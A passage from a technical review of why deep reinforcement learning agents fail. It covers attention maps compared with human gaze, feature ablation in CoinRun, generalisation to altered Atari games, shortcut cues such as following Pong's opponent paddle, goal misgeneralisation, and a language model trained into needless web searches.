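With a long horizon, the value of a situation depends on many things that are not urgent, so training does little to make the network prioritize the enemy. Guo and colleagues suggest that being a little short-sighted helps an agent focus on the most urgent target. Lowering the discount factor γ, which sets the horizon, from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the score by 15% in Seaquest and 18% in Ms. Pac-Man. Averaged over the games, 0.9 gave the best relative score and the most human-like attention, although the default of 0.99 still scored best in most individual games. Agents trained at 0.9999 did poorly even after 200 million samples of play.

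The maps alone don't establish that the gauge distracted the agent. They show only each object's share of the total, and the enemy's share can fall while the agent depends on the enemy as much as before. Comparison with human gaze may also make a long-horizon agent look worse than it is. People remember roughly how much oxygen they have and only glance at the gauge now and then, so an agent that depends on it all the time looks less human without necessarily playing worse. In the failure frame from Seaquest, an agent with the default setting has run out of oxygen, which gives little reason to think it was too careful about the gauge.

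The higher scores are more direct evidence, but they have another possible explanation. Rewards far in the future are harder to predict, so a shorter horizon may make the task easier to learn. A researcher could test the two explanations by placing the same enemy in the same frame for agents with different horizons and seeing which agents avoid it.

### Tracing failures inside a network

*Understanding RL Vision*, by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), studied an agent's failures by examining its neural network, without using human gaze data. The agent was trained with PPO to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. It receives a single colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with its own speed painted into a corner, and has no memory of earlier pictures. The coin is the only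 reward, so when the agent estimates how good its situation is, it is in effect estimating a discounted probability of finishing the level.

The researchers worked out which objects affected that estimate in three steps:

1. They calculated how much each position in one of the network's middle layers added to the estimate or took away from it.
2. They did this for a few thousand frames and grouped the layer's 32 channels into a handful of features that accounted for most of the effect.
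3. They looked at the parts of the game picture that activated each feature most strongly. One feature responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left.

With these features they could follow a failure frame by frame, and they describe three that they picked by hand. In one, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent couldn't avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was going to land dropped below the edge of the picture, and the agent didn't move far enough to reach it. In the third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy.

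The step off the box is a decision failure. The hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform are harder to classify because the relevant object was no longer in the input. A person would probably have remembered it. A saliency map of the critical frame could not reveal the omission, because there would be no buzzsaw to blur. Hilton and colleagues say that failures often result from the agent's lack of memory, and that bad luck commonly contributes too, because the agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities.

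The network also made the opposite error, detecting something that wasn't there. In one frame it misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. In another it misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted a single time step and didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

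### Blinding an agent to one kind of object

The features might still have been a misleading description of the network. To test them, Hilton and colleagues removed one feature at a time and checked whether the agent then failed in the way they expected. If a is the activity of the layer's channels at some position, and v is the pattern across channels that signals a buzzsaw, the edit replaces a with

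a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

This takes out the part of the activity that matches the buzzsaw pattern and leaves the rest. The researchers achieved it by changing the weights of the next layer, with no further training. In practice each pattern was concentrated almost entirely in one channel, so the edit came close to disconnecting that channel. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

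| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. Removing the feature for enemies moving left had a similarly specific effect. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, because enemies can turn round.

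The last row shows that the blindness was only partial. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in about 32% of levels, compared with 13% for the edited agent. The edited agent must therefore have had another way to detect them, even though it had lost its main one. Repeating the edit raised the blindness to at most about 50% before it damaged other abilities.

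This is stronger evidence than a correlation with human gaze because the researchers changed the network's perception and observed the failures that followed. It shows that missing buzzsaws causes deaths by buzzsaw, but the evidence that the original agent's rare deaths happened this way is still a few hand-picked cases. The method also requires interpretable features to remove. Hilton and colleagues found these only after training on many different levels, so an agent trained on one fixed Atari game may not have any.

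### Newer comparisons with human gaze

The comparison of frames before a lost life covered five games and agents trained with PPO, an algorithm from 2017. No published study appears to have repeated it with newer agents or more games, though some recent work compares machine attention with human gaze in other ways.

Krauss and Yairi (2025, *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*) infer attention from players' moves. They extended this work to six games, with agents trained by a newer variant of DQN. Attention maps inferred from human play scored 3.26 for agreement with recent human gaze, and those from the agents' play scored 2.49, on a scale where 1 is chance. They could also predict human moves from a smaller part of the picture, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that people attend to fewer regions than agents do. Krauss and Yairi caution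 that gaze data may exaggerate this difference because they leave out anything people track without looking directly at it. They didn't analyse failures separately.

Outside games, Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded the gaze of ten people looking at 33 pictures of more and less risky places. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, predicted where attention would go, and its predictions broadly matched the recorded gaze. The experiment involved no decisions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would use the same regions when making them.

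*CR-Eyes* is the closest recent work to the original question. It gives a DQN agent something like a human gaze. The agent sees only one patch of the screen at a time, chooses where to look next from a grid of 25 positions, and keeps its last four views. It can also pause the game. Early in a game, its overall attention map resembled the human one, but it looked at things in a different order. In one scene from Asterix, the agent kept looking at an empty area to the right while its character was in the top left corner. It regularly missed approaching enemies, and it paused mostly when it was about to lose, whereas people paused when the situation was complex.

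The paper concludes that saliency maps alone are not enough to judge how an agent samples a scene. This applies more strongly to maps summed over a whole game than to frame-by-frame comparisons, because an agent that looks in the right places on average can still be looking elsewhere when an enemy arrives.

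## New objects, new layouts and game states the agent has never reached

Three kinds of novelty can make an agent fail in a game. An object may be new, like a type of enemy that never appeared in training. Familiar objects may be in a new arrangement, as when the paddle in Breakout sits a few pixels higher than usual. Or the agent may face a situation that the ordinary game allows but its own play never leads to, such as a level it isn't good enough to reach.

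New objects, new layouts and unreached game states overlap, because a level that an agent has never reached often contains new objects and layouts too, but it still helps to distinguish them. A network that has never received a picture of a polar bear has had no chance to learn that polar bears are dangerous, whereas an agent that fails because its character starts one corridor further along had already encountered every object it needed.

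In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort game states into three groups. On-policy states have more than a tiny probability of occurring when the agent follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states occur under some other policy but not under the agent's own. Unreachable states never occur under any policy, although the game's rules still determine what would happen next. For example, a character that starts halfway up the left edge of a grid and must move one column to the right at every step, either straight or diagonally, can never reach the top left corner. If someone placed it there, it could still continue to the goal.

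Witty and colleagues set two conditions for good generalisation, which have to hold for every state in a group and every action:

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ

q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β

Here q_π(s, a) is the average return the agent gets if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. The network's estimate of that return is q̂(s, a), and q*(s, a) is the return a perfect player would get. The researcher chooses the small numbers δ and β. An agent that breaks the first condition misestimates its return, and one that breaks the second plays badly. An ordinary game score covers only on-policy states, and Witty and colleagues consider these the weakest test of generalisation.

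### Late-game frames from expert play

Guo and colleagues tested whether their PPO agents' attention still resembled human attention in situations the agents had never reached. For each game except Freeway, which they again left out, they drew 100 random frames from the expert recordings, using only frames in which the player's score was above the agents' best. The threshold was 350 points in Breakout, 320 in Frostbite, 3,000 in Ms. Pac-Man, 1,800 in Seaquest and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge.

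| Game | Match with human attention, compared with ordinary frames | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | Worse | Objects, including a polar bear |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Worse | Objects, including an enemy and a fire beacon |
| Breakout | Worse by CC, little change by KL | Layouts of bricks |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Better | Faster and more numerous objects |
| Seaquest | Better | Faster and more numerous objects |

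In one Frostbite frame, people focused on the area around the polar bear in the upper right corner. In a frame from Montezuma's Revenge, people focused on the fire beacon, while the agents attended to a skull they knew from training. Guo and colleagues suggest that new objects may explain why human and agent attention matched less well in these two games. They conclude that perception is one of the first obstacles to expert-level play in some games, because the agent has to learn to recognise new objects before it can learn how to respond to them. When no new objects appear, they think attention carries over fairly well and the agent mostly needs a better policy.

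The Breakout result fits this explanation. The agents still attended to the ball and paddle, which would keep KL steady, but the unfamiliar brick layouts may have drawn extra attention, which would lower CC. Guo and colleagues say that more controlled experiments are needed to confirm this and to check whether danger improved the match in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The absence of new objects in those two games explains why the match didn't get worse, but not why it improved.

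The frames also came from different players, an agent for the ordinary frames and people for the late ones. The gaze model learned from those same people, so the human map should be more trustworthy in the late frames. An inaccurate gaze model is therefore a less likely explanation for the drop here than it was in the frames before a lost life. A better human map could also account for some of the improvement in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest.

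A bigger weakness is that the human players knew the games and had very probably seen the polar bear before. Guo and colleagues attribute people's ease with new objects to prior knowledge, but their experiment compares experienced people with inexperienced agents, so it can't show how well a person notices an object on first sight. It also measured only attention. The agents never played on from these frames, so we don't know whether they would have run into the bear.

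### Familiar objects in new places

Witty and colleagues did measure play, in Amidar. The player moves along a grid of tracks, earns points for covering each segment for the first time, and has to avoid five enemies. The game always starts in the same position and the enemies follow fixed paths. The researchers built a replica in which they could edit all of this, and trained a DQN agent with several later refinements on the standard version for about 50 million actions, when its reward levelled off. They then changed the board before the start of a game in one of five ways:

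- removing between one and four enemies
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- adding a vertical segment of track
- marking between one and four of the 88 segments as already covered
- starting the player in a random place, with a gap between it and any enemy

None of these changes adds a new kind of object. The agent had seen covered segments in every game, because it covered them itself. In one example, covering a single segment in advance cut its reward to roughly a tenth, even though this put the board slightly closer to completion. Covered segments and random starts hurt its performance most overall. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered anything.

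The changed boards were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on boards with covered segments earned 77% as much as the standard agent did on the standard board, and agents trained with random starts earned 90%. (With enemies removed, the figure was only 14%. This is puzzling, since fewer enemies should make the game easier, and it leaves that change without a useful benchmark.)

The agent probably did not fail because it overlooked the covered segment. If its output had not depended on the segment, it would have made its usual moves and lost only the points for that segment. Witty and colleagues also found that the states that caused the most trouble produced activity in the network's last layer that was further from any produced in training. The network was therefore reacting strongly to a harmless detail. In the terms used for lost lives, this is closer to a decision failure than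 to a missed object, but the bad decision began when the network processed the picture as unfamiliar.

The agent's value estimates were about right on the standard board but always too high in off-policy and unreachable states, and the more it overestimated, the less reward it earned. The researchers created off-policy states by having the agent take over a game from a person or another agent, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through. Games lasted longer and the overestimates were smaller in these states than on the edited boards.

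Breakout agents can have the opposite problem of reacting too little to a new layout. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which their PPO agent had never seen at the start of a game. The agent mostly coped, though its scores varied a lot. When the ball went straight up, the agent sometimes kept bouncing it off the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress. No agent could have scored with a horizontal launch, because the ball bounces between the side walls forever.

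Tosch and colleagues then tested whether the agent aimed at tunnels through the bricks. For each brick in turn, they removed all the others in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. An agent that builds tunnels on purpose should aim for that brick wherever it is. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and a few other bricks fairly quickly, but the rest took about equally long. From watching it play, the researchers concluded that it hit the ball to predictable places regardless of the layout.

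The agent evidently tracked the ball, but its aim seems to have depended little on the bricks. That looks like a missed-object failure, but the test can't rule out that the agent detected the lone brick and had never learned to aim.

### What happens when the agent is told where the objects are

If agents failed only because they missed objects, labelling the objects should prevent the failures. Kansky, Silver and colleagues came close to testing this in *Schema Networks* (2017). They trained A3C, a close relative of A2C, on ordinary Breakout and then tested it on altered versions without further training. One agent received only the picture, while another also received 34 channels marking which pixels belonged to bricks, balls, walls and parts of the paddle.

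They compared both with their own method, the Schema Network, which works differently from the deep RL agents described so far:

1. It receives a list of objects, or parts of objects, with attributes such as type and position. The method assumes that a separate vision system supplies this list.
2. From recorded play, it learns short rules called schemas. Each one predicts that if certain attributes are present at one time step, perhaps together with a certain action, then an attribute or a reward will follow at the next.
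3. To choose its actions, it looks for the earliest reward that seems achievable, works backwards through the rules to the moves that would produce it, and tries to avoid penalties along the way.

The rules refer to the positions of objects relative to one another, so a rule about a ball hitting a paddle applies wherever the paddle is. The network can therefore plan for a new layout without learning anything more.

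| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that reappears in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored far higher than A3C on every altered version. Labelling the objects may have helped A3C with the raised paddle and the three balls, but this is uncertain because its scores varied so much between games (with a standard deviation of about 17 to 20 points for the raised paddle). The labels made no real difference with the wall or the moving bricks, where a player has to aim in a new way. This suggests that at least part of A3C's problem in those versions was choosing the right actions.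 The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had checked that A3C's output depended on the labels at all.

In another test, hitting a brick earned or lost a point depending on its colour. The bad bricks were scattered at random during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network favoured the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C favoured neither side, averaging −3.8 points when given only the picture and 1.6 when also given the objects.

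These numbers don't show how much A3C lost, because its score on the standard game is missing. It also trained on just 200,000 frames, so it may not have been a strong player even there. Kansky and colleagues did favor A3C in one way, by averaging only the best two of its five training runs while counting all five for their own method. The Schema Network received a perfect list of objects in a game without randomness. Its success shows what an agent can do once it has the objects, but not that it could have found them in the pixels.

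### The games' own variations

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the changes, and they might have picked ones that agents find especially hard. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, avoided this by using the modes and difficulty settings that came with the original Atari cartridges to give players some variety. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of four games and tested it on other versions. For comparison, they trained new DQN agents on each of those versions for the same number of frames. The scores are averages over five training runs:

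| Game and change | DQN from the default version | DQN trained on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: buses appear, traffic is heavier and faster | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero: the game starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: aliens are invisible until one is hit | 179 | 518 |
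| Breakout: bricks are invisible until one is hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |

Agents can fail in states that they could have reached in training but didn't, as DQN did in Hero, a game in which the player goes through a maze to rescue a miner. In the default version, DQN got to level 3 and sometimes level 4. Level 5 adds very little that is new, yet DQN scored only about 6% as much there as agents that had trained from that level. This figure is rough because the comparison agents' scores varied enormously from run to run. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that DQN had memorised routes instead of learning how to get through a maze.

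In the first Freeway variation, the cars look the same as before and the best plan is still to go up and avoid them. DQN managed about half the score of agents trained on that version. It is hard to see why the network would stop detecting cars that hadn't changed, so bad timing seems the likelier cause, although nobody checked what the output depended on. (The paper's list of variations describes this one differently, with buses and heavier traffic as well, but the scores fit the simpler description better.)

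The variation with buses includes new objects, but DQN's score of 0.2 is weak evidence about whether it noticed them. Even agents trained on that version averaged only 4.8, so it was hard to learn. DQN agents that first learned the default version and then trained for another 50 million frames with the buses reached 22.5. Farebrother and colleagues think these agents mainly kept a habit of moving up, which let them find rewards sooner.

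Making bricks or aliens invisible can't show whether an agent fails to perceive them, because they aren't on the screen to be seen. DQN still kept 64% of the comparison score in Breakout, its smallest loss in the table. That would make sense if its aim, like that of the PPO agent in Toybox, didn't depend much on the bricks even when they were visible.

Retraining gives some indirect evidence on whether the visual part of the network was at fault. Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on the default version of Space Invaders with regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on large weights or a few units. Without retraining, these agents scored 456 on a version with moving shields. The researchers then kept only the convolutional layers, reset the rest of the network and trained it for another 50 million frames. The score rose to 998, compared with 754 for agents trained from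 scratch. The early layers had therefore learned something about the picture that was still useful, and the way the later layers used it probably caused part of the original drop in score. The comparison is a little uneven because the early layers had twice as much training.

Regularisation also improved DQN's scores in all three Freeway variations, but lowered its score with the invisible bricks from 43.4 to 31.0. Without regularisation, DQN's scores in the two hardest Freeway variations rose at first as it trained on the default version, then fell as it adapted more closely to that version.

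### Were the changes easy for people?

None of these experiments tested people on the altered games. Kansky and colleagues say that people have no trouble with their Breakout variations, but didn't measure this. Witty and colleagues had four people play Amidar, but only to provide positions from which the agent could take over. The Atari modes were meant for human players, so people can probably handle them, but their scores may still drop. People would probably lose points too if traffic were heavier or a wall crossed the screen.

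The comparisons with agents trained on the altered version show how hard that version is for the same kind of learner. They don't test the claim that agents fail where people succeed, which requires comparing the agent with people who have also practised only the original.

Witty and colleagues found that more varied practice helps. When they began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent scored nearly twice as much on the altered boards and from the positions that people had provided. Longer training slightly lowered its score. However, the agents with more varied practice weren't consistently better when the researchers froze their convolutional layers and retrained the rest for enemies that moved by a different rule. An agent can evidently cope with an altered board without having visual features that suit a new task.

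*Explore-Go* (2024) offers a reason why training in more of the reachable states might help even in unreachable ones. Suppose an agent's own route takes it through rooms where the right move is always down when the background is blue. It can learn to rely on the colour. If it also trains in rooms off that route, where the right move is down but the background has other colours, the colour stops predicting the move. The agent is then more likely to cope with a background colour it has never seen.

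Agents need to train on a wide variety of levels to generalize. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) found in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents playing CoinRun overfitted even to surprisingly large sets of training levels.

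## Right actions taken from the wrong cue

If two cues always agree, a policy based on either one earns the same return. An agent can therefore rely on a shortcut throughout training, because the reward doesn't favor the cue its designers intended.

In the cases below, the reward is for the right thing, but the agent has learned to get it in a way that works only under training conditions. The problem in Kangaroo is different because the reward itself favours punching monkeys.

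### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) discovered the shortcut in Pong while studying agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, then picks the action. In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

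The opponent follows the ball with a small delay. The researchers had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers. Flicker can't be the whole explanation for agents like the original DQN, though, because their input merges neighbouring frames to remove it.

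A deep network has no decision tree to read, so the researchers made saliency maps for PPO and DQN agents playing Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for agents that play properly. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

Hiding the opponent may make the agents fail simply because the image is unfamiliar, though. They had never received an image of Pong without the second paddle, and the Amidar experiments showed that a harmless but unfamiliar detail can make a network fail. A better test leaves the paddle on the screen and breaks only the correlation between its position and the ball's.

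### Freezing the opponent

In a variation called LazyEnemy, the opponent stays where it was after hitting the ball and moves again only when the ball comes back. If anything, this should make it easier to beat. LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games that Blüml and colleagues used to test agents and people. The original source code is not publicly available, so the modifications overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. LazyEnemy reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, resets the opponent's height to what it was a moment earlier.

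None of the agents had any further training. Their scores below are averages of the middle half of 30 games, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad ones:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN, a DQN variant | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN, a DQN variant | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with everything but the objects masked out (two versions) | 18 and 19 | 12 and 12 |
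| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |

A score of 19 means winning 21–2, and −15 means losing 6–21. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. DQN and PPO lost around 85% of their advantage over random play because the opponent stood still for part of each rally.

IMPALA lost only three points, and the uncertainty ranges for its two scores overlap. The agents with masked pictures also kept most of their score, even though the opponent's paddle was still in their input. Training on ordinary Pong evidently doesn't always make an agent depend strongly on the opponent.

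It isn't clear what protected IMPALA. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting experience and its smoother policy updates may have helped, but they did not test this. Its network could also be responsible, but the comparison with PPO can't show whether it was, because the paper is inconsistent about whether PPO used the same kind of network.

The people were non-experts with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and they lost heavily in both versions. They did slightly better against the frozen opponent, which supports the view that the change doesn't make the game harder, though the uncertainty ranges for their scores overlap. At −12.2, they were not far ahead of DQN. The evidence against DQN therefore comes from the size of its drop rather than from a comparison with skilled human play.

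### Why ordinary play hides the cue

Suppose an agent aims its paddle at this height:

target = w × (ball's height) + (1 − w) × (opponent's height)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on the ball. In ordinary Pong the two heights are almost equal, so the target is close to the ball's height whatever w is. Agents with w = 0.9 and w = 0.2 therefore make nearly the same moves and get nearly the same score.

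If the opponent freezes 50 pixels above the point where the ball will arrive, the first agent's target is off by 5 pixels, and its 16-pixel-tall paddle still hits the ball. The second agent's target is off by 40 pixels, so it misses.

A saliency map would mark the ball and the opponent for both agents, because blurring either object changes the output. Real networks are more complicated than this formula, and the ball may affect their output for other reasons, such as helping to determine when they move. To find out which object the agent uses to set its paddle's height, a researcher has to place the ball and the opponent at different heights.

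LazyEnemy leaves some doubt about whether the agents follow the opponent's paddle or play badly because the combination of positions is unfamiliar. A researcher could test this by placing the opponent's paddle at several heights, with the ball in the same place each time, and checking whether the agent's paddle follows.

The case is stronger for the readable agents, because the decision tree shows the comparison between the paddles. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for agents with the full list, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. An agent can evidently play well from the ball alone, but the agents trained on the full list did not learn to do so.

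### The coin at the end of the level

In Pong, an agent that loses its shortcut can no longer return the ball. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in CoinRun can keep all its skills but use them to reach the wrong place.

The player starts at the left of each level, and in the standard levels the coin is always at the right end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles but often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

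The researchers distinguish two ways of failing:

- In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.
- In goal misgeneralisation, it misses the coin but makes its way to the end.

The score is zero either way, so to tell which failure occurred, a researcher has to record where the agent went and know what it was supposed to do. In another example from Langosco and colleagues, a maze contains lines and gems, and going for the gems is goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. CoinRun is less ambiguous because the coin remains the only source of reward after it moves.

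Varying the coin's position in training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels. Agents trained with a larger share were less likely to run past the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The agents could then collect coins anywhere in the level, although they had never encountered one in the first 80%. A likely reason is that even this small range of positions meant running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward, so the coin itself became a better guide than the direction.

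### Whether the agent detected the coin

An agent that runs past a coin may have failed to distinguish it from the background, or it may have detected the coin but not learned to go to it. Both would look the same to someone watching the game.

The policy gains little from using the coin in the standard levels, because going right is enough to succeed. Hilton and colleagues found a feature that detects coins, so a network can still learn to detect them in this game. But they studied a different agent, and a network could use the coin to estimate its chances of success without using it to choose its moves.

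Two experiments come closer to an answer by estimating how many coins an agent would collect by accident. An agent that runs through a level from left to right will touch many of the places where a coin might be. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agents would have collected an invisible coin, to estimate how an agent that ignored the real one would do. The agents ran past the real coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin must have had some effect on their behavior, so they had not failed to detect it altogether.

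The effect looks smaller in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023). After training on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, an agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where it had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come simply from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. If so, the agent might have done as well even if it couldn't see the coin.

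The two experiments used different baselines, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Together, they suggest that the coin had at most a weak influence on the agents' route. Judged by that influence, running past the coin is close to a missed-object failure, even if some part of the network detected it.

Agents learn to collect the coin when its position varies, but this doesn't resolve the question because the extra variety could have taught them either to detect the coin or to act on something they already detected. To find out which, a researcher could take an agent trained on the standard levels and compare its route with the coin visible, invisible and replaced by another object, while checking for network activity that indicates a coin. If that activity were present but the route stayed the same, the agent would be detecting the coin without using it to decide where to go.

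### Cues outside games

Networks that learn by copying an expert, without any reward, have a similar weakness. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings of the driver can learn to predict braking from the light instead of from the pedestrian in the road. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake in time. De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network has mistaken an effect of the expert's action for its cause.

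Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, produced a shortcut on purpose in a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They combined 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, with 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful.
2. They added a cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. It was either a label resembling a reference to a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. None of these indicates whether a question requires a search.
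3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and each cue had its own training run.
4. They tested each trained model on new maths problems with and without its cue, and compared how often it searched the web.

The test problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of easier word problems:

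| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, without and with cue | Search rate on GSM8K, without and with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% and 22.6% | 0.9% and 40.1% |
| "Reference" label | 1.8% and 9.5% | 1.2% and 21.3% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% and 23.4% | 0.0% and 9.5% |

When the researchers trained on the same questions without a cue, adding a cue during testing raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. The cues therefore had little effect until training linked them to searching.

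Some of these needless searches would be hard to detect from the answers. With the web-index label, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem, much as an agent in ordinary Pong can follow the wrong paddle and still win. The answer-tag instruction did more harm, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%.

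Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding cues associated with code, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems in training. This did not make the model use Python noticeably more on factual questions than it did after training without cues. They think this is because the model had learned the factual task but not the maths task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on maths.

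The code cues might also have been too weak to create a shortcut, so the researchers swapped the two sets of cues. Code cues on the factual questions raised the rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. Search cues on the maths problems did not clearly increase the use of Python. In these runs, a strong shortcut appeared only when the model had learned the task and the cue also suggested the tool.

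Yang and colleagues conclude that a model may become more prone to shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of only two tasks, with one model and one run per condition.

They also varied how reliable the answer-tag instruction was as a cue. When all the training questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase fell to 11.7 points when 80% of those questions were factual, and to zero when 70% were. The threshold could easily shift with another run or cue, but the result resembles the one in CoinRun, where training examples that broke the link between the coin and the end of the level made the shortcut less common.

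Finally, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points, half the value of a correct answer, for every unnecessary call. The search rate on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not drop. The maths results alone can't show that the model had learned when to search, because a model that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well on them.

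## What people bring to an unfamiliar game, and how general-purpose models fare

Guo and colleagues attribute people's ease with new objects to prior knowledge, but the players in their recordings already knew the games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed how things in a game looked but not how they worked, and timed people new to the game on each version.

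The first experiment used a small platform game in which a robot must climb ladders and avoid fire and an angry pink creature to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played a version whose textures gave no hint of what anything was or did, and they took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A deep RL agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

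The agent therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people in the original game and about 600 times as many in the disguised one. People kept much of their advantage in the disguised game, where they could still see separate objects and still knew that things fall and what arrow keys do.

### Hiding prior knowledge piece by piece

For their main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. They made different versions of the game and recruited 120 new players for each. Some versions hid affordances, which are the actions an object allows, such as standing on it or climbing it.

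| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning hidden: objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed: for example, enemies look like coins and ladders like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Meaning hidden, and dummy blocks conceal which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
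| Affordances hidden: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders work only with an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All the visual knowledge hidden at once | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Players took close to three minutes when the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, and about as long when the researchers reversed the arrow keys.

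In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. People who recognised the key and the door knew what to do before they received any reward.

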